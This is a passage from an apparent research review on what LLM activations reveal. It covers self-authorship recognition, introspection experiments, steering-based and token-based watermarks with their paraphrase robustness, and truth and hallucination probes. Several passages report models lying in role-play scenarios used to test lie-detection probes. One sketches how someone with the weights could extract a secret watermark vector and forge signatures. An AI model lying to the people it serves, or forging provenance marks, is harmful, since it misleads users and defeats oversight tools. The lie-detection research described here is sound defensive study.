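(The paper gives Llama's average as 66.19%, but its four scores average 66.7%.)

The scores after the edit measure the classifier, because it chose the answer using labelled texts and the edit pushed $h$ so far towards the chosen word that the model had to say it. If someone had swapped the labels, the same edit would have produced the wrong answers just as reliably. Zhou and colleagues describe the edit as awakening an awareness that the models already have, but the scores don't establish that. They do show that, for the two Qwen models at least, the activation behind the answer separated the authors far better than the answer did.

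Zhou and colleagues blame the loss on the model's final step, which turns $h$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$P = \text{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

They argue that this step destroys information because softmax can't be inverted and the matrix $W$ has limited rank. For the full list of probabilities, this is unconvincing. Softmax loses only a constant added to all the scores. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 possible tokens, and their probabilities normally provide more than enough equations to recover the 4,096 numbers in $h$. The loss comes when all of this is reduced to one word. Whether "yes" beats "no" depends only on

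$$(w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})^\top h + b_{\text{yes}} - b_{\text{no}},$$

where $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are the rows of $W$ for the two words. This reads $h$ along a single direction. If that direction is the second axis in the example above, (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) both score 2 and get the same answer, although their projection energies clearly differ.

As further evidence, Zhou and colleagues report that the predicted probabilities for texts by different authors become much more alike once the prompt asks a yes-or-no question about who wrote them. That would happen anyway, because nearly all the probability after such a question goes to "yes" and "no", whatever the text was.

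### Disowning a prefilled word

A model still in a conversation has another source of evidence in its cache, which holds keys and values from before it responded. These may reflect what it was about to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether Claude models use them. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and doesn't rely on the model rereading its own output. The model must also represent the state internally before reporting it, though he says his experiments offer only indirect evidence of that.

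Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. He then repeated the conversation, adding a vector for that word to the activations over the original sentence. This time, Claude Opus 4.1 said much more often that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

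Lindsey tested 50 combinations of sentence and word, with two controls. A vector for a random word reduced the denials less than the matching vector did. Adding the matching vector only after the prefilled word didn't have a similar effect. Claude's answer therefore depends on its activations from before the word appeared. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and when the vector was added slightly over halfway through the layers.

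The added vector could make the sentence seem related to bread, so "bread" would be a natural reply even if Claude doesn't remember an intention. Claude could still copy the sentence accurately, which shows that the vector hadn't erased the words but doesn't rule out this association. Lindsey accepts that the model might work out afresh what it would have said, read a stored plan, or do something in between.

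He also stresses that these abilities are unreliable. When he injected a concept and asked the models whether they noticed an unusual thought, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and injection strength. A model that reads a finished essay doesn't have the cache from when it was written, so it can use only the words.

### The missing link between pattern and answer

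A probe can succeed where the model fails because the probe is trained on labeled examples. Ardoin and colleagues trained their classifier on thousands of texts, each labeled with its author, so it could learn which differences mattered and which side was "self". A model answering a question gets no such labels. Its training must already have taught it to carry the pattern to the point where it answers and to connect it with "I wrote this". Predicting the next word doesn't require this connection, which would explain why the base version of Llama-3-8B had the pattern but answered at random.

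Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, observed the two steps separately, although for a different property. They placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message, so the models could not rely on style to recognise their own message. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations distinguished the assistant's message from the others. Seven of these 13 models also recognised the message as their own when asked, and none of the other 12 did. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for the assistant's message and at most 0.07 for the others.

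Li and colleagues then edited six of the seven models that recognised their messages. At each layer, they replaced the assistant message's values along the eight directions that best distinguished the two roles with the values from the user's version. The rate at which the models claimed the message fell to 0.07 or less. So models can report a pattern in their activations, and their reports depend on it. But six other models had the pattern and didn't report it. Writing style is probably even harder to report, because special tokens mark the role of every message but nothing marks whose style a text is in.

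If the link is missing, labelled examples should help to supply it. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models on small sets of texts labelled with the correct answer to "did you write this?". The models' accuracy generally improved in question formats they hadn't practised, and on average also for other kinds of text, though coding was sometimes an exception. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers didn't examine activations and the training may also have taught the models to notice new features.

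The researchers also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim texts by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own, and it did so even in formats outside its training. When it ranked answers from several models, it placed Qwen's 1.14 ranks higher on average than before this training.

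## Can a signature be planted in text and recovered?

Researchers can plant a signature by steering a model while it writes, and recover it from the words alone. Ardoin and colleagues steered two copies of Llama-3.1-8B with different random vectors, and a trained classifier identified the right copy for 99.1% of the texts. But the signature weakens when another model paraphrases the text, and some published tests don't distinguish it from the general style of machine writing.

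*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fingerprints, the marks a model leaves by itself, from watermarks, the marks someone adds on purpose. A planted signature is therefore a kind of watermark.

### Random sparse steering, step by step

The method of Ardoin and colleagues has five steps:

1. Draw a random vector $v$ with as many entries as an activation. Set 99.7% of the entries to zero and draw the rest uniformly between −1 and 1.
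2. While the model writes, add $5v$ to the activation at the middle layer for every generated token.
3. Later, run the finished text through the same model without steering and record the activations at that layer.
4. Compare each token's activation with the candidate vectors, using either cosine similarity or a trained network. Each token then votes for one vector.
5. Attribute the text to the vector with the most votes.

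For Llama-3.1-8B, about 12 of the 4,096 entries of $v$ are not zero. The square of a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 is 1/3 on average, which gives the added vector a length of about

$$\lVert 5v \rVert \approx 5\sqrt{12 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 10.$$

A dense vector, with no entries set to zero, would have a length of about 185 at the same strength. Two sparse vectors have about a 3.5% chance of sharing a non-zero position, so they are nearly always at exact right angles.

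The finished text can carry the signature only in its choice of words. If one of the 12 numbers tends to be higher in texts about cooking, raising it makes the model slightly more likely to write "simmer". When the unsteered model then reads "simmer", the number is slightly higher again. Real effects are probably more diffuse, and Ardoin and colleagues found no obvious artefacts in the texts. They suggest that random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the directions that carry meaning, so the signature and the content don't interfere. This can be only roughly true, because a vector that didn't affect the choice of words would leave nothing to recover.

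### Results by model, number of vectors and token position

For the main test, each model completed 1,000 prompts under each of two vectors, writing up to 512 tokens per prompt. The prompts were either questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" or the first six words of recent Guardian articles. The table shows the trained network's F1 scores, averaged over five pairs of vectors. Guessing would give about 50%.

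| Model | Questions, per token | Questions, per text | News, per token | News, per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.0% | 85.3% | 69.5% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.3% | 95.5% | 75.5% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 99.1% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.3% | 100% | 94.6% | 100% |

Larger models gave better results, but the comparison isn't quite fair because every model had the same strength and share of zeros, so smaller models received shorter vectors. Llama-3.2-1B has activations of 2,048 numbers, which leaves about six non-zero entries and an added vector of length about 7. Weaker steering may explain part of its lower score. The strength of the steering relative to each model's usual activations may also have differed.

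When Ardoin and colleagues used more vectors, up to 20, the scores fell but stayed well above guessing. To label many more copies, they propose adding several vectors at once, with the presence or absence of each one encoding a bit. Ten vectors would distinguish 1,024 copies. They haven't tested this. With five of the ten vectors active at full strength, the combined added vector would have a length of about 22, up from 10 for a single vector, and the text would probably get worse. Weaker vectors would make each bit harder to read.

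The first tokens of a text are the hardest to attribute, with an accuracy close to guessing. After three tokens, steering has had only three chances to change a word, while the activation at token 400 can reflect every earlier choice through attention. Attribution from a single late token is almost as accurate as the vote over the whole text. Ardoin and colleagues still count the early tokens so that the method can be used on texts of any length. It would probably be much less accurate on the one-sentence summaries from their authorship experiment, which end before the signature builds up.

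### Recovering the vector without training

Unlike the trained network, which needs thousands of labelled tokens for every vector, cosine similarity needs only the vectors themselves. Each token counts as a vote for the vector that has the higher cosine similarity to the token's activation. The next table compares the accuracy of the two methods for two vectors, before and after a strong paraphrase.

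| Method | Original, per token | Original, per text | Paraphrased, per token | Paraphrased, per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 62.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% | 77.8% |
| Trained network | 90.5% | 99.1% | 80.0% | 89.3% |

The cosine result is the best evidence that the text carries a trace of the vector itself, because the cosine test works only if rereading the text shifts the activations towards the steering vector. A network could learn to tell the two copies apart by any difference in their habits, such as a preference for certain words.

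The vote is much less accurate than it would be if the tokens were independent. With an accuracy of 62.9%, we would then expect 322 correct votes out of 512, with a standard deviation of about 11. The vote would fail only if at most 256 were correct, six standard deviations below that, which would happen about once in a billion texts. Even for texts of 100 tokens, the vote would be right more than 99% of the time. The actual vote was wrong for 15.4% of texts, about as often as a vote by 15 independent tokens would be. Tokens in the same text must therefore tend to make the same mistakes.

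One likely reason is that the cosine with a sparse vector depends on only 12 of the activation's numbers and its overall length. If one of these numbers is high in all texts about politics, most tokens in a political article will vote for the same vector, whichever one steered the model. Longer texts wouldn't help much, because the extra tokens would share the bias. Subtracting the average activation of unsteered texts on similar topics might reduce this bias. The trained network can learn to correct for some of these biases, which may partly explain its higher accuracy.

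### The cost in quality

Ardoin and colleagues measured quality with a classifier that rates texts from 0 to 1. Averaged over the four models, steering raised the score by 3.8% for news and lowered it by 0.9% for answers to questions. Some individual models' scores for answers changed more, falling from 0.55 to 0.48 for Ministral-3-8B and rising from 0.65 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B. Random steering seems unlikely to improve answers this much, so the classifier may be responding to something other than quality. Ardoin and colleagues warn that the classifier penalises some formatting regardless of content.

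Ardoin and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. With one worked example in the prompt, steering reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 65.9% to 65.1%, and that of Ministral-3-8B from 74.2% to 70.1%. With five examples, Ministral fell from 75.1% to 70.5%. Its perplexity on answers to questions also more than doubled, from 8.1 to 18.0, although the researchers saw no disruption when they read the texts. Ministral had the most recoverable signature and its performance worsened the most, so the same vector probably disturbs it more than Llama.

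Ardoin and colleagues chose sparse vectors because they expected these to do less damage. To check, they compared sparse and dense vectors at many strengths on the harder task of telling steered Llama-3-8B text from unsteered. Sparse vectors gave a better trade-off between quality and detection. Varying the strength matters because a dense vector at strength 5 would be 18 times as long as a sparse one.

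The reason for this advantage is unclear. As Elhage and colleagues explained, the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary in principle, so a random vector with 12 non-zero entries should harm the text as much as a random dense vector of the same length. Training may give some axes a special role, or five vectors of each kind may have been too few for a reliable comparison. Individual vectors differed considerably in how much they harmed the text and how easy they were to detect.

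### The green-list watermark

The usual benchmark for planted signatures works on tokens instead of activations. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant $\delta$ to the scores of all green tokens before sampling the next token. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, setting $\delta = 2$ raises the green token's probability from 50% to 88%. But if the red token starts at 99%, it only falls to 93%, so the watermark hardly affects tokens that are nearly certain.

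Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists from the text and count the green tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, and $g$ of the text's $T$ tokens are green, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

In a text of 200 tokens with $\gamma = 0.5$, an author who ignores the lists will use about 100 green tokens. Watermarked texts averaged 159.5, which gives a $z$ of 8.4. With a threshold of 4, the test detected 98.4% of these texts, at a theoretical false-positive rate of 0.003%. Most of the misses were texts where the model had few likely next tokens, such as passages it had memorised.

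This test has two practical advantages over reading activations. It doesn't need the model, and its false-positive rate follows from the random lists, so nobody has to estimate it from examples of human writing. (Repeated phrases break the assumption behind the formula, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each one only once.)

### Human text and paraphrases

Ardoin and colleagues tested how well their method and the green-list watermark distinguish watermarked texts from human ones, before and after paraphrasing. The paraphrasing was done by DIPPER, a language model with 11 billion parameters that rewrites several sentences at a time. Their method held up better to paraphrasing than the green list did, especially on news.

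In this comparison, the network could succeed without detecting the planted vector, because unsteered machine text is already easy to separate from human text. Paraphrasing doesn't remove that shortcut, because DIPPER is also a language model and its output has its own machine style. Machine style can't help the green-list test, which only counts tokens from the lists.

Ardoin and colleagues then paraphrased the human texts as well. Their method became less accurate, while the green-list watermark's accuracy hardly changed. They describe paraphrased human text as a kind of spoofing, in which the detector misclassifies it as the model's text. A detector that responded only to the secret vector should not make this error, because nobody steered DIPPER, the paraphraser, with that vector, so the network must partly be detecting machine style.

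In the test with two vectors, the trained network can't rely on a general machine style to tell the two groups of texts apart, because both come from the same model and DIPPER paraphrases both. It still classified 89.3% of the paraphrased texts correctly. The planted signature therefore survives paraphrasing, but the error rate rises from 0.9% to 10.7%.

Even this test lacks a "neither" option, which a real detector needs. A network trained on two vectors has to assign every text to one of them, including texts by people and by other models. A better test would combine paraphrased texts from people, the unsteered model and several steered copies, and measure how often the detector wrongly reports a given vector.

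### Steered against unsteered text

In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) tested whether a probe can separate steered from unsteered text after paraphrasing. He steered Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B with directions for formality, sentiment and complexity, and with a random direction. At every token, he added a vector whose length was a fixed share of the activation's length. He then paraphrased the texts using either DIPPER or Pegasus, which rewrote each sentence separately. Finally, he averaged the paraphrased texts' activations and trained a logistic regression on them.

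The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.2-1B. The perplexity ratio compares watermarked text with ordinary text, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Pletenev considers a ratio below 1.15 acceptable for practical use.

| Watermark | Perplexity ratio | AUROC after Pegasus | AUROC after DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, $\delta = 3$ | 1.06 | 81% | 65% |
| Sentiment, 10% | 1.03 | 65% | 59% |
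| Random, 20% | 1.13 | 61% | 57% |
| Formality, 20% | 1.05 | 57% | 52% |
| Random, 40% | 1.98 | 86% | 78% |

At similar fluency, the green list was easier to detect than any steering direction. Steering became as detectable only when it visibly damaged the text. On Qwen, the two were about equally hard to detect after DIPPER paraphrasing, with AUROCs of 56% for the green list and 59% for the best steering direction.

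Damaged text can also have low perplexity, because repetition is easy to predict. Steering Qwen strongly towards formality gave an AUROC of 98% and a perplexity ratio of only 1.15, but one text in ten had collapsed into a loop. Ardoin and colleagues reduce this risk by discouraging repeated tokens when they steer. If they didn't apply the same penalty to the unsteered texts, the penalty could help a classifier tell steered from unsteered text, although it can't explain the results for two steered copies.

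Pletenev concludes that steering leaves a general disturbance in the text rather than a meaningful mark. Steering along a random direction was often easier to detect than steering along a meaningful one at the same strength. The signal was also about equally strong at all layers, and never strongest at the layer he had steered. These results count against the hope that a mark could survive paraphrasing by being part of the text's meaning.

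This is less of a problem for Ardoin and colleagues, who use random directions on purpose. Pletenev didn't test whether one can tell two random vectors apart, or whether the reread activations point towards the vector $v$ he added. A trained probe can pick up changed wording at any layer, so equal performance across layers doesn't rule out that the activations align with $v$ at the steered layer.

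Pletenev's results raise doubts about small models. He gives a typical activation length of about 100 for the middle of Llama-3.2-1B. If that also holds in the experiment of Ardoin and colleagues, their added vector, with a length of 7, is only about 7% as long as the activations. Pletenev's weakest setting was 10%, and there the AUROC for a random direction was 52% after paraphrasing with Pegasus and 51% with DIPPER. Ardoin and colleagues report an F1 of about 85% for this model, but on unparaphrased texts. Their texts were also longer, at up to 512 tokens compared with 150 for Pletenev. They also separated two steered copies, which should be easier than separating a steered copy from an unsteered one, because two steered copies are $\sqrt{2}$ times as far apart if their vectors are equally long and at right angles.

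Pletenev expects larger models to give the same negative result, but Ardoin and colleagues got better results at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion, which suggests otherwise. With Llama-3.1-8B, the perplexity ratio was only about 1.05 on both datasets, well within Pletenev's limit, and the network still identified almost every unparaphrased text. Repeating Pletenev's test at 8 billion parameters would help settle the disagreement.

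### Choosing among natural sentences

Steering and green lists both change the model's predictions. *SAEMark* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) plants the watermark without changing them. A secret key gives a target number for each sentence. The model writes up to 50 candidates for the sentence, and the software keeps the one whose score is closest to the target.

The score comes from a sparse autoencoder on a separate small model. For each token, Yu and colleagues find the most active feature, ignoring features that respond to nearly everything. They then calculate the selected features' share of the total feature activity in the sentence. A text carries the watermark if the scores of its sentences follow the sequence of targets.

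More candidates make a close match more likely. In the worst case, a single candidate has about a 9% chance of landing close enough to the target. With $N$ candidates, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.09)^N,$$

or about 61% for 10 candidates, 85% for 20 and 99% for 50. With 50 candidates, SAEMark reached an F1 of 99.7% on English text and 99.2% on Chinese text, but only 66.3% on computer code. It can also carry a longer message than a yes or no. At a fixed text length, it identified one of 1,024 users with over 90% accuracy and one of 8,192 with 75%.

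SAEMark needs only finished sentences from the model, so it also works with closed models. However, the model has to write up to 50 times as much text. Yu and colleagues report that SAEMark was still about three times as fast as the green-list watermark, because standard software can generate many candidates in parallel but isn't optimised for changing token scores. That speed advantage depends on the software and on having spare computing capacity.

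### Steering grammar instead of random numbers

Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) also steer activations in *SLAM*, but towards grammatical forms such as the passive voice or a particular tense. They collected 46,579 pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different grammar, and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ between the two sentences in a pair. A secret key selects some of the resulting directions for each document. If the signature in a finished text is too weak, the model generates the text again, up to a total of four attempts.

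The detector runs the text through the model and projects the resulting activations onto the selected directions. It subtracts the average projection for unwatermarked texts, divides by the standard error, and combines the results into one score. Subtracting the average removes the kind of constant bias that may affect the cosine votes of Ardoin and colleagues. With a threshold of 2, the detector detected the watermark in all 100 test texts from both Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B.

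Harel-Canada and Sahai compared several watermarks on Gemma-2 2B. The table shows the share of watermarked texts detected at a false-positive rate of about 2.3%, and the change in text quality as scored by a reward model. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, chooses tokens in a tournament based on a secret key.

| Watermark | Unaltered | Some words deleted | Paraphrased with DIPPER | Change in quality |
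|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 99% | 56% | −9.1 |
| SynthID | 99% | 50% | 29% | −2.8 |
| SAEMark | 99% | 2% | 4% | −0.6 |
| SLAM | 100% | 100% | 12% | −1.3 |

SLAM's signature survives changes to individual words because the grammar mostly stays the same, but DIPPER removes it by restructuring sentences. The green list's effect depends heavily on the setting. It lowered the score by 9.1 points here, although Pletenev found a perplexity ratio of only 1.06 for a strong version. The results for SAEMark also conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, who found it robust to deleted and replaced words. Harel-Canada and Sahai were testing a competitor's method, and the two teams used different texts and thresholds, so an independent comparison would be useful.

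No published test includes both SLAM and random sparse steering, but their results can be roughly compared. If the detector's scores are normally distributed, the 89.3% accuracy of Ardoin and colleagues after DIPPER corresponds to detecting about 69% of texts at a false-positive rate of 2.3%. Against unsteered text, where the groups are closer together by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, it would detect about 40%. Both estimates are higher than SLAM's 12%, but only the first is higher than the green list's 56%. The models and texts differ, so these figures are only a guide.

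A false-positive rate of 2.3% is also too high for most uses. It would wrongly flag about 219 of the 9,500 human texts in the earlier example, while the green list at a threshold of 4 would wrongly flag fewer than one. Harel-Canada and Sahai estimated their rate from a normal curve fitted to 100 texts by the unwatermarked model, so the rate for human writing could be quite different.

### Access, cost and secrecy

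The four approaches suit different users, mainly because they require different kinds of access.

| Watermark | Needed to plant it | Needed to detect it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Token scores | Secret key | Little computation |
| SAEMark | Finished sentences | Key and a separate small model | Up to 50 candidates per sentence |
| SLAM | Activations | Key and the model's activations | Writing takes about 1.65 times as long |
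| Random sparse steering | Activations | Vector and the model's activations | Almost none for writing, one rereading for detection |

Random sparse steering makes a signature easy to plant, but only someone with the model's weights can check for it. A company could use it to identify which of its own deployments produced a text. If the company uses the trained network, it has to retrain the network when it adds a vector, and it can't assume the network will work on new kinds of text or with other models.

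All of these methods depend on a secret. Ardoin and colleagues point out that someone who learns the vector and the layer can steer another copy of the model to produce texts with a false signature. The success of cosine retrieval suggests that an attacker with the weights could learn the vector by rereading many steered texts, subtracting the average activation of unsteered ones and looking for about 12 numbers that stand out. Nobody has reported trying this. Ardoin and colleagues suggest changing the vector during generation on a secret schedule, which would make such averages less informative, but they haven't tested how well the signature could then be recovered.

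## Do activations show whether an answer is right?

Activations show quite reliably whether a simple factual statement is true. They can also help predict whether a model's answer is correct, even before the model starts writing it. But these predictions are much better on some datasets than on others.

Studies of "truth" and "hallucination" in activations look for three different properties. Truth is a property of a statement that the model reads, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which is false whoever wrote it. Correctness is a property of an answer that the model has given. Success depends on both the question and the model, and researchers try to predict it before the model answers. If a model asked for the capital of Australia names Canberra in seven out of ten attempts, its success rate on that question is 70%. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) similarly distinguishes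 hallucination detectors that read the activations before the model generates an answer from those that read them afterwards.

A probe for one of these properties can fail on another. If a model lies because a prompt gives it a reason to, its activations may still resemble those for false statements, so a truth probe could catch the lie. But if the model has learned a wrong fact, its activations may resemble those for true statements, and the same probe would miss the mistake.

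### Truth and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a model true and false statements on several topics and trained a small neural network to classify them from the model's activations. The network was highly accurate, but all its training statements were affirmative, as Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recount in *Truth is Universal*. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that it failed on negated statements, such as "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'". They concluded that the network had learned something that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general.

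Marks and Tegmark replied that a probe needs both affirmative and negated statements in its training set. When they trained on both kinds about one topic, the probe also worked on other topics and on new types of sentence. One of their probes was the mean difference. Their results did not show whether models have one direction for truth or a separate one for each type of sentence.

Bürger and colleagues answer this by approximating the activation of a statement as

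$$\hat a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so only for affirmative statements, and its sign flips when the statement is negated. Least squares gives both directions.

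The formula explains the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found. For affirmative statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is $2(t_G + t_P)$. For negated statements, it is $2(t_G - t_P)$. A mean difference trained only on affirmative statements therefore points along $t_G + t_P$, and the gap between true and false negated statements along this direction is proportional to

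$$(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2.$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe still ranks negated statements correctly on average. If they are equally long, the probe does no better than chance, and if $t_P$ is longer, it ranks the statements backwards.

In LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 98%. On topics left out of the training set, a classifier built on $t_G$ was right 93.9% of the time and logistic regression 94.6%. So logistic regression does just as well on simple statements once its training set includes negated ones.

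The new classifier had a clearer advantage on lies. Bürger and colleagues had LLaMA3-8B play roles such as an estate agent who either had or lacked a reason to hide a termite problem. Although trained only on simple statements, the classifier distinguished lies from truthful replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the mean difference and 79% for logistic regression. However, the test covered only the 104 of 208 replies that one of the researchers had judged to be clear lies or clearly truthful, so accuracy in practice would probably be lower.

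### Layers and harder statements

The balance between $t_G$ and $t_P$ changes from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$.

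Since this share grows with the square of a direction's length, the formula predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will rank negated ones backwards in early layers and correctly in later ones. Poulis and colleagues found this pattern, although they used logistic regression instead of a mean difference. In layers 4 to 10, their probe had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, so it ranked almost every pair of true and false statements backwards. In the middle layers, it worked on both affirmative and negated statements. They conclude that the pair of directions Bürger and colleagues found in layer 12 of a closely related model is a transitional stage in the model's processing.

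Levinstein and Herrmann's objection therefore holds for many individual probes, but it doesn't rule out a general truth signal. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require several steps, such as the equation "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and claims about how many cities in a list are in Germany. The signal was weaker for these statements. Probes could detect truth only in later layers, and their directions changed more from one layer to the next.

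The score also depends on how researchers fit the direction. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a direction computed from pairs of statements, without training a probe, reached an AUROC of 93.8% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, while a trained linear probe on the same activations reached 98.9%. With shuffled labels, the untrained method still averaged 58.8%, because choosing the best layer inflates the score. When the layer is chosen this way, a shuffled-label score is therefore a better baseline than 50%.

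A probe can sometimes read from a model's activations whether a statement is true even when the model judges the statement wrongly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes could tell true from false negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models judged them poorly. Post-training fixed this. To locate the change, Laubrock swapped activations between the two versions of four models. From about the middle layers on, swapping activations at the tokens after the statement transferred the improvement, while swapping those at the statement itself contributed only in earlier layers. Post-training therefore seems to have changed mainly how the models use the information. Similarly, the chat version of Llama-3-8B could answer questions about authorship that its base version could not.

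### Correctness of an answer

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or that the source material doesn't support. Several simpler signals might reveal a hallucination without activations, such as the log probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens, or P(True), the probability it assigns to "true" when asked whether the answer is right.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a detector may only be picking up differences in wording. When they repeated the test on one of these four, HaluEval, with answers the model wrote freely, their own probe's AUROC fell from 96% to 62%.

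The table shows some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The probe in the first row is a version of Azaria and Mitchell's that uses logistic regression on the answer's last token. HaluBench contains questions from several fields, and RAGTruth contains answers based on supplied documents. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions and is one of the four datasets with both answers in the prompt.

| Detector | HaluBench | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth |
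|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| Classifier trained on token log probabilities | 76% | 62% | 52% |
| P(True) | 60% | 68% | 55% |
| Average log probability | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Text similarity | 77% | 69% | not tested |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison, since both detectors learn from labelled answers. The activations add 15 points on HaluBench and 13 on TruthfulQA, but nothing on RAGTruth. The probe's advantage on HaluBench would look more than twice as large against the average log probability, but part of that difference comes from training on labelled answers.

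It is less clear what activations add beyond the text itself. The text-similarity score compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, but someone using a detector wouldn't have the reference answer. The score can reveal a flaw in a dataset, but not how well an ordinary text classifier would do. Testing that requires a classifier trained on the words of the question and answer. Similar classifiers did nearly as well as activation-based detectors in the authorship experiments.

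Hussain and Kantarcioglu's figures are also uncertain. They write that every method scored between 43% and 57% on RAGTruth, but their results include 78% for a method that compares ten sampled answers and 39% for another probe. They describe text similarity as close to chance on HaluBench, but their results give it 77%. Their own probe has an AUROC of 91% on HaluBench in the main results but 80% in a later comparison that also trains and tests it there. The probe's advantage over log probabilities is large enough that it may remain after corrections, but its exact size is doubtful.

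#### Whose activations?

A correctness probe can read the activations of a different model from the one that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that probes on a separate observer model can detect hallucinations, including those of closed models. The twelve models that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested also seem to have been observers, since these datasets label existing answers.

An observer can't read the writer's uncertainty directly, so it can only detect a hallucination from the text, for example when the answer contradicts the supplied document or something the observer learned in training. That may be enough when both models have the same document, but it's less likely to be when the writer answers from memory, because the two models may have learned different facts. *Grounding Probes* doesn't test the writers' own activations, so we can't tell how much accuracy is lost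 by using an observer's instead.

The study also uses RAGTruth, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes did no better than guessing. A lack of data may partly explain this, since those probes had at most 400 training examples and one of them used over 49,000 numbers per answer.

### Agreement between sets of neurons

When a model answers the same question many times, researchers can compare the answers' activations without any labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, do this with sets of active neurons. They calculate how much neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ contributes to the token $y$ that the model generates:

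$$f(i, \ell, y) = \text{SiLU}\!\left(x W_g^\ell\right)_i \cdot \left(W_u W_{\text{out}}^\ell\right)_{y,i}.$$

The first factor measures how active the neuron is, given the input $x$ to its feed-forward network. The second measures how much the neuron's output weights raise the score of token $y$. For each token, the method takes the 64 largest contributions in every layer and, from these, keeps the 500 or so largest overall. The active set $N$ of an answer contains every neuron kept for at least one token.

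The similarity of two answers is the Jaccard index of their sets:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{|N_i \cap N_j|}{|N_i \cup N_j|}.$$

If two answers each activate 600 neurons and share 300 of them, the index is 300/900, or 0.33. On a set of competition math problems, correct answers tended to form clusters, with incorrect ones at the edges. Correct answers also activated fewer neurons, even when Chen and colleagues compared them with incorrect ones after the same number of tokens.

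They generate 64 answers for each problem, add up each answer's similarities to its nearest neighbours, and select the answer with the highest total. The table compares this method's accuracy with the average accuracy of all 64 answers and with the accuracy of a majority vote on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Model | Average answer | Majority vote | Neuron agreement |
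|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 74.6% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction version | 51.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% |

Neuron agreement never beat the majority vote here, and with the third model it was far behind. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it almost matched the vote. The method's main appeal is that it can also be used where answers can't easily be put to a vote, as with computer code. On three coding benchmarks and three models, it beat the average answer in only five of nine cases. Averaged over all the benchmarks, it gained 1.6 to 3.2 points, depending on the model.

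Chen and colleagues also tried starting 64 answers, selecting one after 32 tokens, and finishing only that one. They report that this saves about 98% of the tokens needed to write all 64 answers in full. Writing a single random answer would save about as much (63/64, or 98.4%), so that is the fair comparison. On AIME, early selection beat a random answer by 3 to 8 points. On GPQA, it gained about one point with the first model and lost 2.0 and 0.6 points with the other two.

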